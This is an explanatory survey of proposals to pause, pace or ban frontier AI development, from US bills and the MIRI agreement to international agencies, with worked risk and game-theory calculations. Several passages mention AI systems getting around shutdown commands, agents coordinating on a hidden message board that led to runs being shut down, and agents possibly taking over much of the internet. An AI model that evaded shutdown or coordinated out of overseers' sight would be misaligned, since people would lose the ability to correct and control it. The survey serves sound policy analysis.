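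| Permanent ban | Never build the system | Only a repeal | The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence |

"Pacing" is the loosest of these words. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it for any rule that controls when companies develop AI above a chosen level of capability, and the simplest version it describes is a complete stop. Amodei also uses the word, but says it doesn't mean halting. Two supporters of pacing may therefore disagree about whether anyone should stop training models.

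### From six months to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No lab paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company less than four months later.

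The letter set a minimum length for the pause but didn't tie it to any test result. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from later that year, tied pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed a set of these tests would pause some of its work, other developers would pause similar work, and all of them would wait while the first investigated. No developer would have to pause until a model failed. However, competitors who agree to hold back a product can closely resemble a cartel, and the proposal identified antitrust law as a serious obstacle.

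In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories soon afterwards. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the plan had "strong public buy-in". This makes it a pause with very demanding conditions for ending it, although many people describe it as a ban. The statement did not specify who would judge the consensus, how to measure buy-in or what to do about a country that refused. The detailed designs are attempts to address these gaps.

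### Stopping first and writing the rules afterwards

The Sanders–Casar bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had rules in place. After that, Roll Call reports, a developer would have to submit a plan before starting development and get the department's final approval before releasing a system to the public. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting around shutdown commands. It may be impossible to be confident that a capability is gone, because researchers have often recovered abilities that further training seemed to have removed.

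Pausing development until the rules are written shifts the harm of delay onto companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies can carry on while the regulator is slow, so they have little reason to hurry it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, they would lose money every week until the department finished its rules, so they would probably lobby hard for it to get staff and funding. They would also lobby for rules that were quick to write, which might not be good ones.

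The penalties are the harshest in any of the American proposals. A person who violates or tries to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means revoking the company's charter, the document that legally creates it, so that it has to dissolve. States issue these charters, so a federal law would need its own way to force a dissolution.

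A company's models can survive its dissolution. In an ordinary liquidation, the weights would be an asset for creditors to sell, perhaps to a less careful owner. The bill would have the department supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but a company could also be dissolved for training an advanced model that falls short of superintelligence during the pause, and the law would need to specify what happens to that model too.

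The sponsors' summary lists no fines, so a prosecutor might have to choose between ending a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and doing nothing. The usual cautionary example is Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002. Tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Smaller penalties for smaller violations would make the pause more credible, because companies would expect the government to impose them.

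Even some groups worried about superintelligence have withheld support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was needed. Sanders had already proposed a different restriction in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. A building freeze is easy to police because data centres are hard to hide, but it wouldn't stop a company from training a more capable model in those it already has.

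### Limits on training and on ideas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, has drafted the strictest of the detailed plans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially decades. The coalition would stop development before AGI, because an AGI able to do AI research could develop superintelligence by itself.

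The agreement sorts new training runs by computation:

- above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model;
- between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run;
- below 10^22, no approval is necessary.

The upper limit is a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. It is lower than the computation used to train some fairly modest models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

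A limit on computation alone would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. On that trend, the computation needed for an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would fall to 10^22 after n years, where

3^n = 100, so n ≈ 4.2

In just over four years, then, anyone could train a model as capable as those forbidden today without permission. A single invention can also bring years of this progress at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect.

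Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a higher limit. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*, would cap all the computation that goes into a model's output at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The cap was meant to stop a future runaway, and it was well above the models of the day when Aguirre wrote. But xAI's Grok-3 passed 10^26 operations in February 2025. If the largest training run grew 4.6-fold a year after that, as in Epoch AI's median projection, it would have reached 10^27 by about August 2026, and the cap would now restrict current work.

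Aguirre also proposes limiting running systems to 10^20 operations per second, roughly the full capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This cap would cover a very large number of agents working together, which the bills in Congress miss, but not the thousand or so agents in the Hugging Face incident if they ran on fewer chips than that.

Aguirre proposes computation caps as a backstop against superintelligence. For AGI his main tool is liability, which would be heaviest for systems that are highly capable, highly general and highly autonomous. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A company could avoid this by giving up one of the properties, for example by selling a highly capable general system that takes no actions of its own. Licences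 would follow, with requirements that rise with capability. The threat of prison helps deter executives when the harm could exceed what their company is able to pay. However, the products that companies most want to sell in 2026 are general, capable agents, so the scheme would work against the industry's strongest commercial incentive.

Aguirre admits that the caps would become outdated much as training thresholds do, and that faster hardware would bring ever smaller groups of chips under the rules. MIRI would address the same problem by restricting research, which is more intrusive but might stay effective for longer.

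### Slowing down by rule

The AI Futures Project is best known for detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an international effort to slow AI down, including a requirement to publish all AI research. In that scenario, countries agree among themselves before any of them regulates seriously at home. *How to pace the US frontier*, which followed a few weeks of petitions and disclosures in the summer of 2026, starts at home instead. The group wrote it in under a week, calls it tentative and offers four options:

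- **Stop.** Companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which leaves none for training.
- **Ration computing power.** At least 70% serves outside customers and 25% goes to safety research whose results the company must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
- **Hold back new models.** Companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
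- **Cap the risk.** Outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum, such as 1% a month.

The group would start with the simplest option and work towards the risk cap, choosing either rationing or the nine-month rule along the way.

If a company now spends half its computing power on development, rationing would cut that share to 5%. The forecasters assume that discoveries from the safety share would be equivalent to another 5%, so development would continue with about a fifth of the resources it has today. Regulators can rarely tell safety research from ordinary research, but because safety results must be published, a company that used its safety share to improve its products would have to give the results to its rivals, and so would have little reason to try.

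Fixed percentages slow progress most while models are still fairly weak. The forecasters would prefer to slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and capable models could help with safety research. A risk cap would do this, because a company with a good safety case could go faster and one that caught its model misbehaving would have to deal with the problem. It is also the most demanding option for assessors, who would have the same trouble as an IVO in estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

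The suggested number is alarming in itself. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe after 17 months would be

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

The forecasters acknowledge that this risk is high. They offer it as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, compared with a 75% risk if development continues at full speed. A reader who puts the full-speed risk near 1% would find the scheme excessive, and one who accepts the 75% figure might well ask why the government should permit the development at all.

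The team would start aggressive pacing when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members would start now, and all members want trials immediately, particularly of a rule reserving 5–20% of computing power for published safety work.

### What the companies' own people asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. There were 1,171 signatories at an early count and 1,324 at a later one quoted by Willison. The signatories warned that AI research might soon become automated and accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international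 effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

The letter asks for mechanisms to slow AI development to be built, but it doesn't ask anyone to use them yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It contains no threshold, date or commitment by the companies, and Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. This is probably why so many rivals could sign it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the US government.

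State legislators soon asked for the same thing. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic had raised in June. A government order would avoid this problem, since the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other.

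*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published later in September, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. Amodei worried that such a group might take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. In the essay's three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei accepts that some coordination between companies would need government help to be legal.

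Amodei's essay dismisses the 2023 letter. He thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now would be useful. Scher and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. They say nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so waiting until it is worth studying risks waiting too long. Both arguments seem partly right, and which matters more depends on how much warning there would be before models became dangerous.

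In November, as part of its own commitment, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Amodei said the wait might grow, and that the training delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

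How much would 14 days slow anything down? Researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the difference between the two. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/s) days

With s = 1.3, a 14-day wait delays progress by about three days, a 90-day wait by about three weeks, and the AI Futures Project's nine-month wait by about two months. If each new model doubled the speed, the 14-day wait would delay progress by seven days. The rule therefore causes more delay when progress is accelerating, which is when its supporters most want it. But Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is right that Anthropic's 14-day version is very small. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point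 of greatest danger. Even if each day of waiting delayed progress by a full day, six waits would delay it by only 84 days.

A wait could still give people time to find a fault in a model before that model shapes its successor. Fourteen days looks short for that too, since at OpenAI about seven weeks passed between the first signs of the agents' message board and the decision to start shutting down the runs.

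Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the industry pacing itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the commercial race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown that bound every company equally would tend to preserve the leader's position. That is a good reason to have somebody else set the limits, but it has little bearing on whether limits are needed, and so far Anthropic has mostly slowed itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that on the day Anthropic announced its wait, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They expect those limits to change over time.

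### The race as a game

Nearly everyone who wants a slowdown says that slowing down alone would put anyone who did it at too great a disadvantage. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Imagine two countries, A and B, each deciding whether to pause or race. The numbers are invented. Leading alone is worth 100 to a country, arriving together is worth 60 to each, and falling behind is worth 20. A catastrophe costs both of them 100. Its probability is 5% if both pause, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. If both pause, each can expect

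0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 100 = 52

The other outcomes follow in the same way, with A's score first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 52, 52 | 2, 70 |
| **A races** | 70, 2 | 28, 28 |

Country A does better by racing whether country B pauses (70 against 52) or races (28 against 2). B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 28, although each would get 52 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a country that pauses alone gets the worst result, 2.

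**Higher risk.** Now suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% when one country races and 40% when both do. Racing against a country that has paused is then worth 40, less than the 52 from pausing together, so neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause. In this example, breaking the pause stops being worthwhile once the risk from a single racer passes 24%. But if B races anyway, A scores −4 by racing and −16 by pausing, so each country wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

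A country would want to pause alone only if its own racing greatly increased the danger. If one country's racing carried a 30% risk, a second country would want to pause only if joining the race would push the total risk above 47.5%.

**A good chance of getting caught.** Return to the original numbers and suppose that B notices A's cheating with probability d, early enough to resume its own programme. A then gets 28 if B notices and 70 if B doesn't. Cheating stops paying when

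28d + 70(1 − d) < 52

which means that d must be above about 43%. So a mutual pause can be stable even between countries that care mainly about winning, provided that each can watch the other fairly well. This is why the MIRI agreement gives so much space to tracking chips.

The players may not see the payoffs this way. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A leader who believes this and thinks the risk of catastrophe is close to zero would see no advantage in a joint pause over a race, and so nothing to negotiate. Most of the disagreement about the race is about the size of the risk, and evidence about that would change more minds than a better-designed treaty.

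The table also doesn't distinguish short pauses from long ones. A country with a lead can pause for a while without falling behind. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4–8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. Scher and colleagues estimate about six months. On either estimate, a short pause in the United States would be much less of a disadvantage than the 2 in the table suggests, and a pause of several years would need China to join.

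Poor security further weakens the case for racing. If China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, going faster mainly produces better models for China to steal. Slowing down while improving security might even widen the American lead.

A law solves the problem between companies in one country, since no company has to trust the others to obey. Casar acknowledged that some in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Amodei goes further in the November essay and still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against a six-month pause.

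### What delay would cost

Amodei's other reason for opposing a pause is that it would delay the benefits of AI. This is personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how much the risk would have to fall to justify the wait. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, so that each year of delay costs 6 million lives. Killing everyone alive would cost about 8 billion. On lives alone, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that outcome by

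6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

A 20-year halt would need to lower the risk of extinction from AI by at least 1.5 percentage points. Scher and colleagues cite experts who put that risk at around 10%, so removing even a fifth of it would be enough. For someone who puts the risk at 0.5%, no 20-year halt could meet the requirement, because the whole risk is smaller than the reduction needed.

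The calculation probably overstates the number of lives a pause would lose, because people would keep the models they already have and narrow medical systems could continue. It also leaves out financial effects. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a sudden halt could cause a financial crisis. That is an argument for announcing limits in advance. The calculation's weakest assumption is that a delay reduces risk. If nobody did useful safety research during it, a one-year pause would lose 6 million lives without reducing the risk.

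### Policing research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but say that limits on computation would fail without them. They would enforce the restrictions with interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

American law would make such restrictions difficult. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Bomb designs were already secret by law, whereas most AI research is ordinary mathematics and programming, which courts would be even more reluctant to let officials suppress. A law against running certain experiments would be more likely to survive in court than one against publishing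 ideas.

The number of researchers may also matter less than it did when MIRI wrote the plan in 2025. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. The Straits Times reports that evaluators at METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Inspectors can interview scientists about forbidden work, but a company could give that work to a thousand AI agents. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI could do much of AI research, an agreement would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and would be more invasive. That point may already have arrived, in which case the published agreement is too weak for its purpose.

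Some readers will worry about governments tracking researchers and centralising computing power. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence, with little public oversight. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

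The AI Futures Project's publication rule is milder than a ban, since it keeps the same research legal but removes the profit from it. The rule works better in an international agreement than in one country alone, because published American research would also help Chinese companies.

### How a pause would end

Chips and better algorithms could accumulate during a pause. If the largest training run would otherwise have grown 4.6-fold a year, a company could in principle jump to a run about 21 times larger (4.6 squared) when a two-year pause ended. If algorithms had also kept improving threefold a year, the combined effect would be like a 190-fold increase in computation, without intermediate steps that people could study. The jump might be smaller in practice, because companies might buy fewer chips during the pause and investors might hesitate. Still, the first model after a long pause could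 be much more capable than anything its makers had tested.

This is a serious objection to a pause with a fixed end date. It is weaker against the other designs, because a regulator can lift a limit gradually, for example by allowing each new run to be at most three times the size of the last. The AI Futures Project worries more that an agreement could collapse, leaving nobody to enforce such steps. For that case, *Plan A* includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both sides would lose their chips if the agreement broke down, so neither would gain by breaking it. That would prevent a surge, but both rivals would have to accept a threat to some of their most valuable infrastructure.

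A pause that depends on conditions may never end. Under the MIRI agreement, the conditions might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Researchers can't fully test a method for controlling superintelligence without a superintelligence to test it on, so a sceptic could always say that the evidence was incomplete. The United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governs the agreement. If each could veto a change, either could keep the limits in place for reasons unrelated to safety.

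The Sanders–Casar pause has an easier condition for ending, which is that a department exists and has rules in place, but opponents of AI in Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department. The bill's ban on superintelligence has no condition for ending, so it would remain until Congress changed the law, even if scientists learned to control such a system.

Biology offers two encouraging precedents for a pause. In July 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met in California seven months later, agreed on precautions and allowed most of the work to resume. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the freeze in December 2017 after adopting a review process. Both pauses ended once there was a procedure for deciding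 which work could go ahead, not once the work was proven safe. But AI developers, unlike those laboratories, have a trillion-dollar market for their results, and AI can help design the next experiment.

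## International agreements and agencies

A national licence or pause binds only the developers within reach of that country's courts. An international body, as proposed, would extend similar rules to developers elsewhere. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new bodies, many modelled on institutions governments built for nuclear energy and particle physics.

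### Five jobs and the bodies that do them elsewhere

An international body could set standards, carry out inspections, restrict access to chips, conduct joint research or distribute the benefits. There is a familiar model for each of these functions, though none fits AGI exactly.

| Job | Usual model | How it works there | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | States agree safety rules and apply them to their own airlines | Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part fails, but nobody can do this for an AI model |
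| Inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors account for nuclear material | A chip looks the same whether its task is permitted or forbidden |
| Restrict a key input | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Members export nuclear material only to places under IAEA safeguards | Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, and nobody can copy uranium |
| Research jointly | CERN, the European physics laboratory | States share the cost of large machines and publish the results | Frontier AI has military uses, so members could not publish freely |
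| Share benefits | The IAEA's fuel bank | It holds uranium that can run a power station but is too weak for a bomb | A general-purpose model has no grade that is useful but harmless |

The IAEA is the most popular comparison, partly because it does several of these jobs at once. But it can't close a plant. If its board finds a country in breach, the board reports this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a bomb three years later.

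The International Atomic Energy Agency took decades to acquire the inspection powers that people now want to copy. It opened in 1957 and issued its first inspection rules in 1961. States agreed on a model for thorough inspections in the early 1970s, and inspectors got much better access to undeclared sites only after 1997. An AI agency that developed at the same pace would have comparable powers in the 2060s.

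Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends the comparison with nuclear technology against the objection that AI is intangible software. The finished model is software, but training it takes large, expensive data centres that outsiders can detect. Chips are also easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of dual-use nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. This argument works well for training runs but less well for existing models, because a thief who takes the weights needs far fewer chips to run them than the developer needed to train them.

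An agency could inspect governments instead of companies. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Trager and others under which an international organisation would certify that a country regulates AI properly, and certified countries would put up trade barriers against uncertified ones. This would expose fewer trade secrets to foreign inspectors. But a government that wanted its own companies to get ahead could run a lax regulator that appeared to meet the standards.

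CERN exists because particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Belfield expected AI to follow the same path, with a training run of 10^29 operations by 2030 needing about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. So far companies have funded the work themselves, which weakens the financial case for a joint laboratory but not the safety case. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested pairing a CERN for AGI with a monitor like the IAEA and another body to supervise them, according to NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*.

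Countries that accept limits are usually offered a share of the benefits in return. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for help with nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager, whose work Maas and Villalobos review, argue that such a bargain suits both sides when one is clearly ahead and the other has no hope of catching up, which they call the "Hopeless Laggard effect". Most of the world might accept such a bargain, but China is much less likely to, because its developers are only months behind.

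### Belfield's four linked institutions

Belfield's plan starts with national rules. Governments would move from requiring notice of large training runs to requiring risk assessments and perhaps advance approval. An International AI Agency would then make those rules consistent across countries, monitor companies and eventually send auditors into data centres. It could grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes that the United States and its allies formed in 2024.

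Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. They would lift this sanction once the country complied. Only a few countries would need to take part, since the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The restrictions would affect few buyers, because Belfield estimates that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to be covered.

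The last institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would carry out the largest training runs. Companies could still legally train their own frontier models, but chip makers would sell first, and eventually perhaps only, to the project, so companies outside it would fall behind.

Belfield considers three ways for the partners to vote: unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. All three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and consult the others, who could leave if they disliked the result. The model for this arrangement is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get limited access. Belfield concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

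Belfield also ranks an allied project against a purely American one and against leaving development to companies. The allied project comes first for five qualities, including legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, second for security and last for feasibility. Belfield argues, in part, that a government would struggle to plan a surprise attack secretly if it had to involve its allies. That is plausible, but a rival would still see a bloc of its adversaries building the most powerful AI while denying it chips.

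China would probably be outside both the agency and the project. Belfield thinks espionage makes a joint US–Chinese laboratory neither feasible nor desirable. But the chips agreement, unlike ordinary export controls, offers China a way to regain access by accepting inspections. Without China, the plan would bind the countries that already cooperate and leave the main rivalry unchanged.

The sanction also works worst against the country that most needs restraining, the United States, which designs the chips. Its allies could in theory withhold the machines and factories that make them, but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection.

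Time is a problem too. Belfield argues that countries can't usefully stockpile chips, because each generation is soon out of date. This is true for a country trying to keep up with the leaders. If danger begins at a fixed level of ability, old chips remain useful. On the estimate that algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, a cluster that can manage a run of 10^25 operations today could in four years match a model that now takes

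3^4 × 10^25 ≈ 8 × 10^26

operations. Withholding chips would delay such a country without stopping it.

### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty drafts by others and then outlines a new one. The existing drafts differ most on how much computation used in training should trigger oversight, with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model that most people would now find barely usable.

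Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to the national safety institutes. Their treaty would then work as follows:

1. A developer above the threshold opens its model to a safety institute or another public body at agreed points during training. The evaluators can examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers.
2. Accredited private firms audit the developer's security and the way it manages risk.
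3. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the government responsible makes sure that development pauses.
4. Cloud companies identify their large customers and report how much computation they use, and governments track chips and allow inspections.

Unlike MIRI's draft agreement, this treaty would let developers continue at any scale as long as their models passed. It would cover both civilian and military models, with no exemption for an international laboratory. It would need both the United States and China as members to be effective.

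The proposal is unclear about who could halt development. Its summary gives a network of institutes the authority to pause development, but its detailed provisions make states responsible for enforcement. Security clearances may also limit each institute's most intrusive tests to models from its own country, so the other institutes would have to accept its results. The outline has no voting rule or court to settle a dispute if, for example, the Chinese institute passes a Chinese model that the American institute, working from a redacted report, thinks is dangerous.

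It is also unclear who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but the duty to pause begins only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. A finished treaty would need to choose, because an institute that had found no proof either way would not know what to do. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes could demand safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risk is below a set figure. American nuclear regulators have such a figure for damage to a reactor's core, less than once in 10,000 years, but nobody has agreed on one for AI.

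They do not specify a penalty for a state that refuses to pause a model. They consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining and cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

### One laboratory for the world

A third design, proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), would end the race to develop advanced AI by giving a single international facility the sole right to do so. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below 10^24 operations.

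Member states would order cloud companies to block larger training runs. Member states would also check on each other and cut off chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Governments would need to police developers directly too, because Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres. Enforcement through cloud companies may have looked simpler in 2023.

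The facility would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build provably safe versions. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to stronger models, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be narrow scientific systems, such as tools for finding medicines, and all members would share the results.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose an organization that any country could join, but they would let few people into its facilities. They want isolated computers, background checks, secrecy agreements with prison terms for breaking them, and a neutral site, perhaps in Singapore. They cite the Manhattan Project, which they say stayed secret from 1942 to 1946 although some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Belfield draws the opposite lesson from the same project, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

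One site may still be easier to guard than several. If each of five companies has a 4% chance a year of losing its best model to thieves, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.96^5 ≈ 18%

A single laboratory would make theft less likely overall, even if its own risk were four times that of any one company. This calculation does not include the risk that the laboratory's own managers could misuse what it built when nobody else had a comparable system.

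Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules and set political feasibility aside. The closest precedent failed over these issues. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority with a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were in place, and that no country could veto punishment for a violation. The proposed laboratory would face a similar dispute today over whether American companies had to hand over their models before China stopped its own work.

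A related plan, Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), would also have the consortium prevent illegal development elsewhere, so the same body would build advanced AI and police its competitors. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Congress split the commission up in 1974, largely because critics thought that promoting nuclear power had weakened its work as a regulator.

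### The plan for the UN General Assembly

The UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly consists of former presidents of the Assembly and has less power than its name suggests. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) compares it to Britain's House of Lords. The council convened a panel on AGI led by Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures think tank. *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (Di Berardo, 2025) lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese governance scholar Lan Xue among the panel's members.

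Their report, published by the council under its initials as UNCPGA (2025), asks for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI. The session would discuss four steps:

- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments early;
- an international system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy;
- a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad aims first and leaves detailed rules to later agreements called protocols;
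- a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency.

The convention would sort systems by risk, with licensing for some, joint research facilities for more dangerous ones and red lines for everyone. The plan's main advantage over Belfield's is that every UN member could take part. The report leaves voting, inspections and penalties to the negotiators. The report also expresses caution about the agency. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes managing AGI as far more complex than managing nuclear systems.

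The observatory is the easiest to start because it would need no power over anyone. Certification is the hardest to do honestly, because tests cannot yet show that a system is safe and a UN certificate would carry more prestige than a private auditor's report.

Framework conventions can lead to binding limits quickly or slowly. Governments agreed on a convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and added binding limits two years later. They agreed on a climate convention in 1992, and its first binding targets took effect in 2005. Chemical companies could soon sell substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, whereas fossil fuels were much harder to replace. Frontier AI looks more like the climate case, because no safer product does the same job.

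A majority of UN members could call the special session on their own. In May 2026, a year after the report came out, Glenn was still urging governments to request the session. Glenn also proposed that a "Committee of the Willing" study the agency and that the Inter-Parliamentary Union draft model licensing laws. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue where, according to UN News (2025), governments are to share significant AI incidents. But Glenn quotes Bengio as saying the panel has no working group on AGI.

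| Design | Members | Who decides | Main powers | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | US allies, probably without China | The US government in the joint project; not specified for the agency | Certify national rules, inspect, run the largest training jointly | No advanced chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | The US and China needed | National safety institutes, with no voting rule | Audit models and require a pause | None named |
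| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state that accepts the moratorium | Not specified | Sole right to train above 10^24 operations | No chips, designs or manufacturing equipment |
| UNCPGA | All UN members | Left to negotiation | Monitor, certify, agree protocols | Not specified |

### What governments have done

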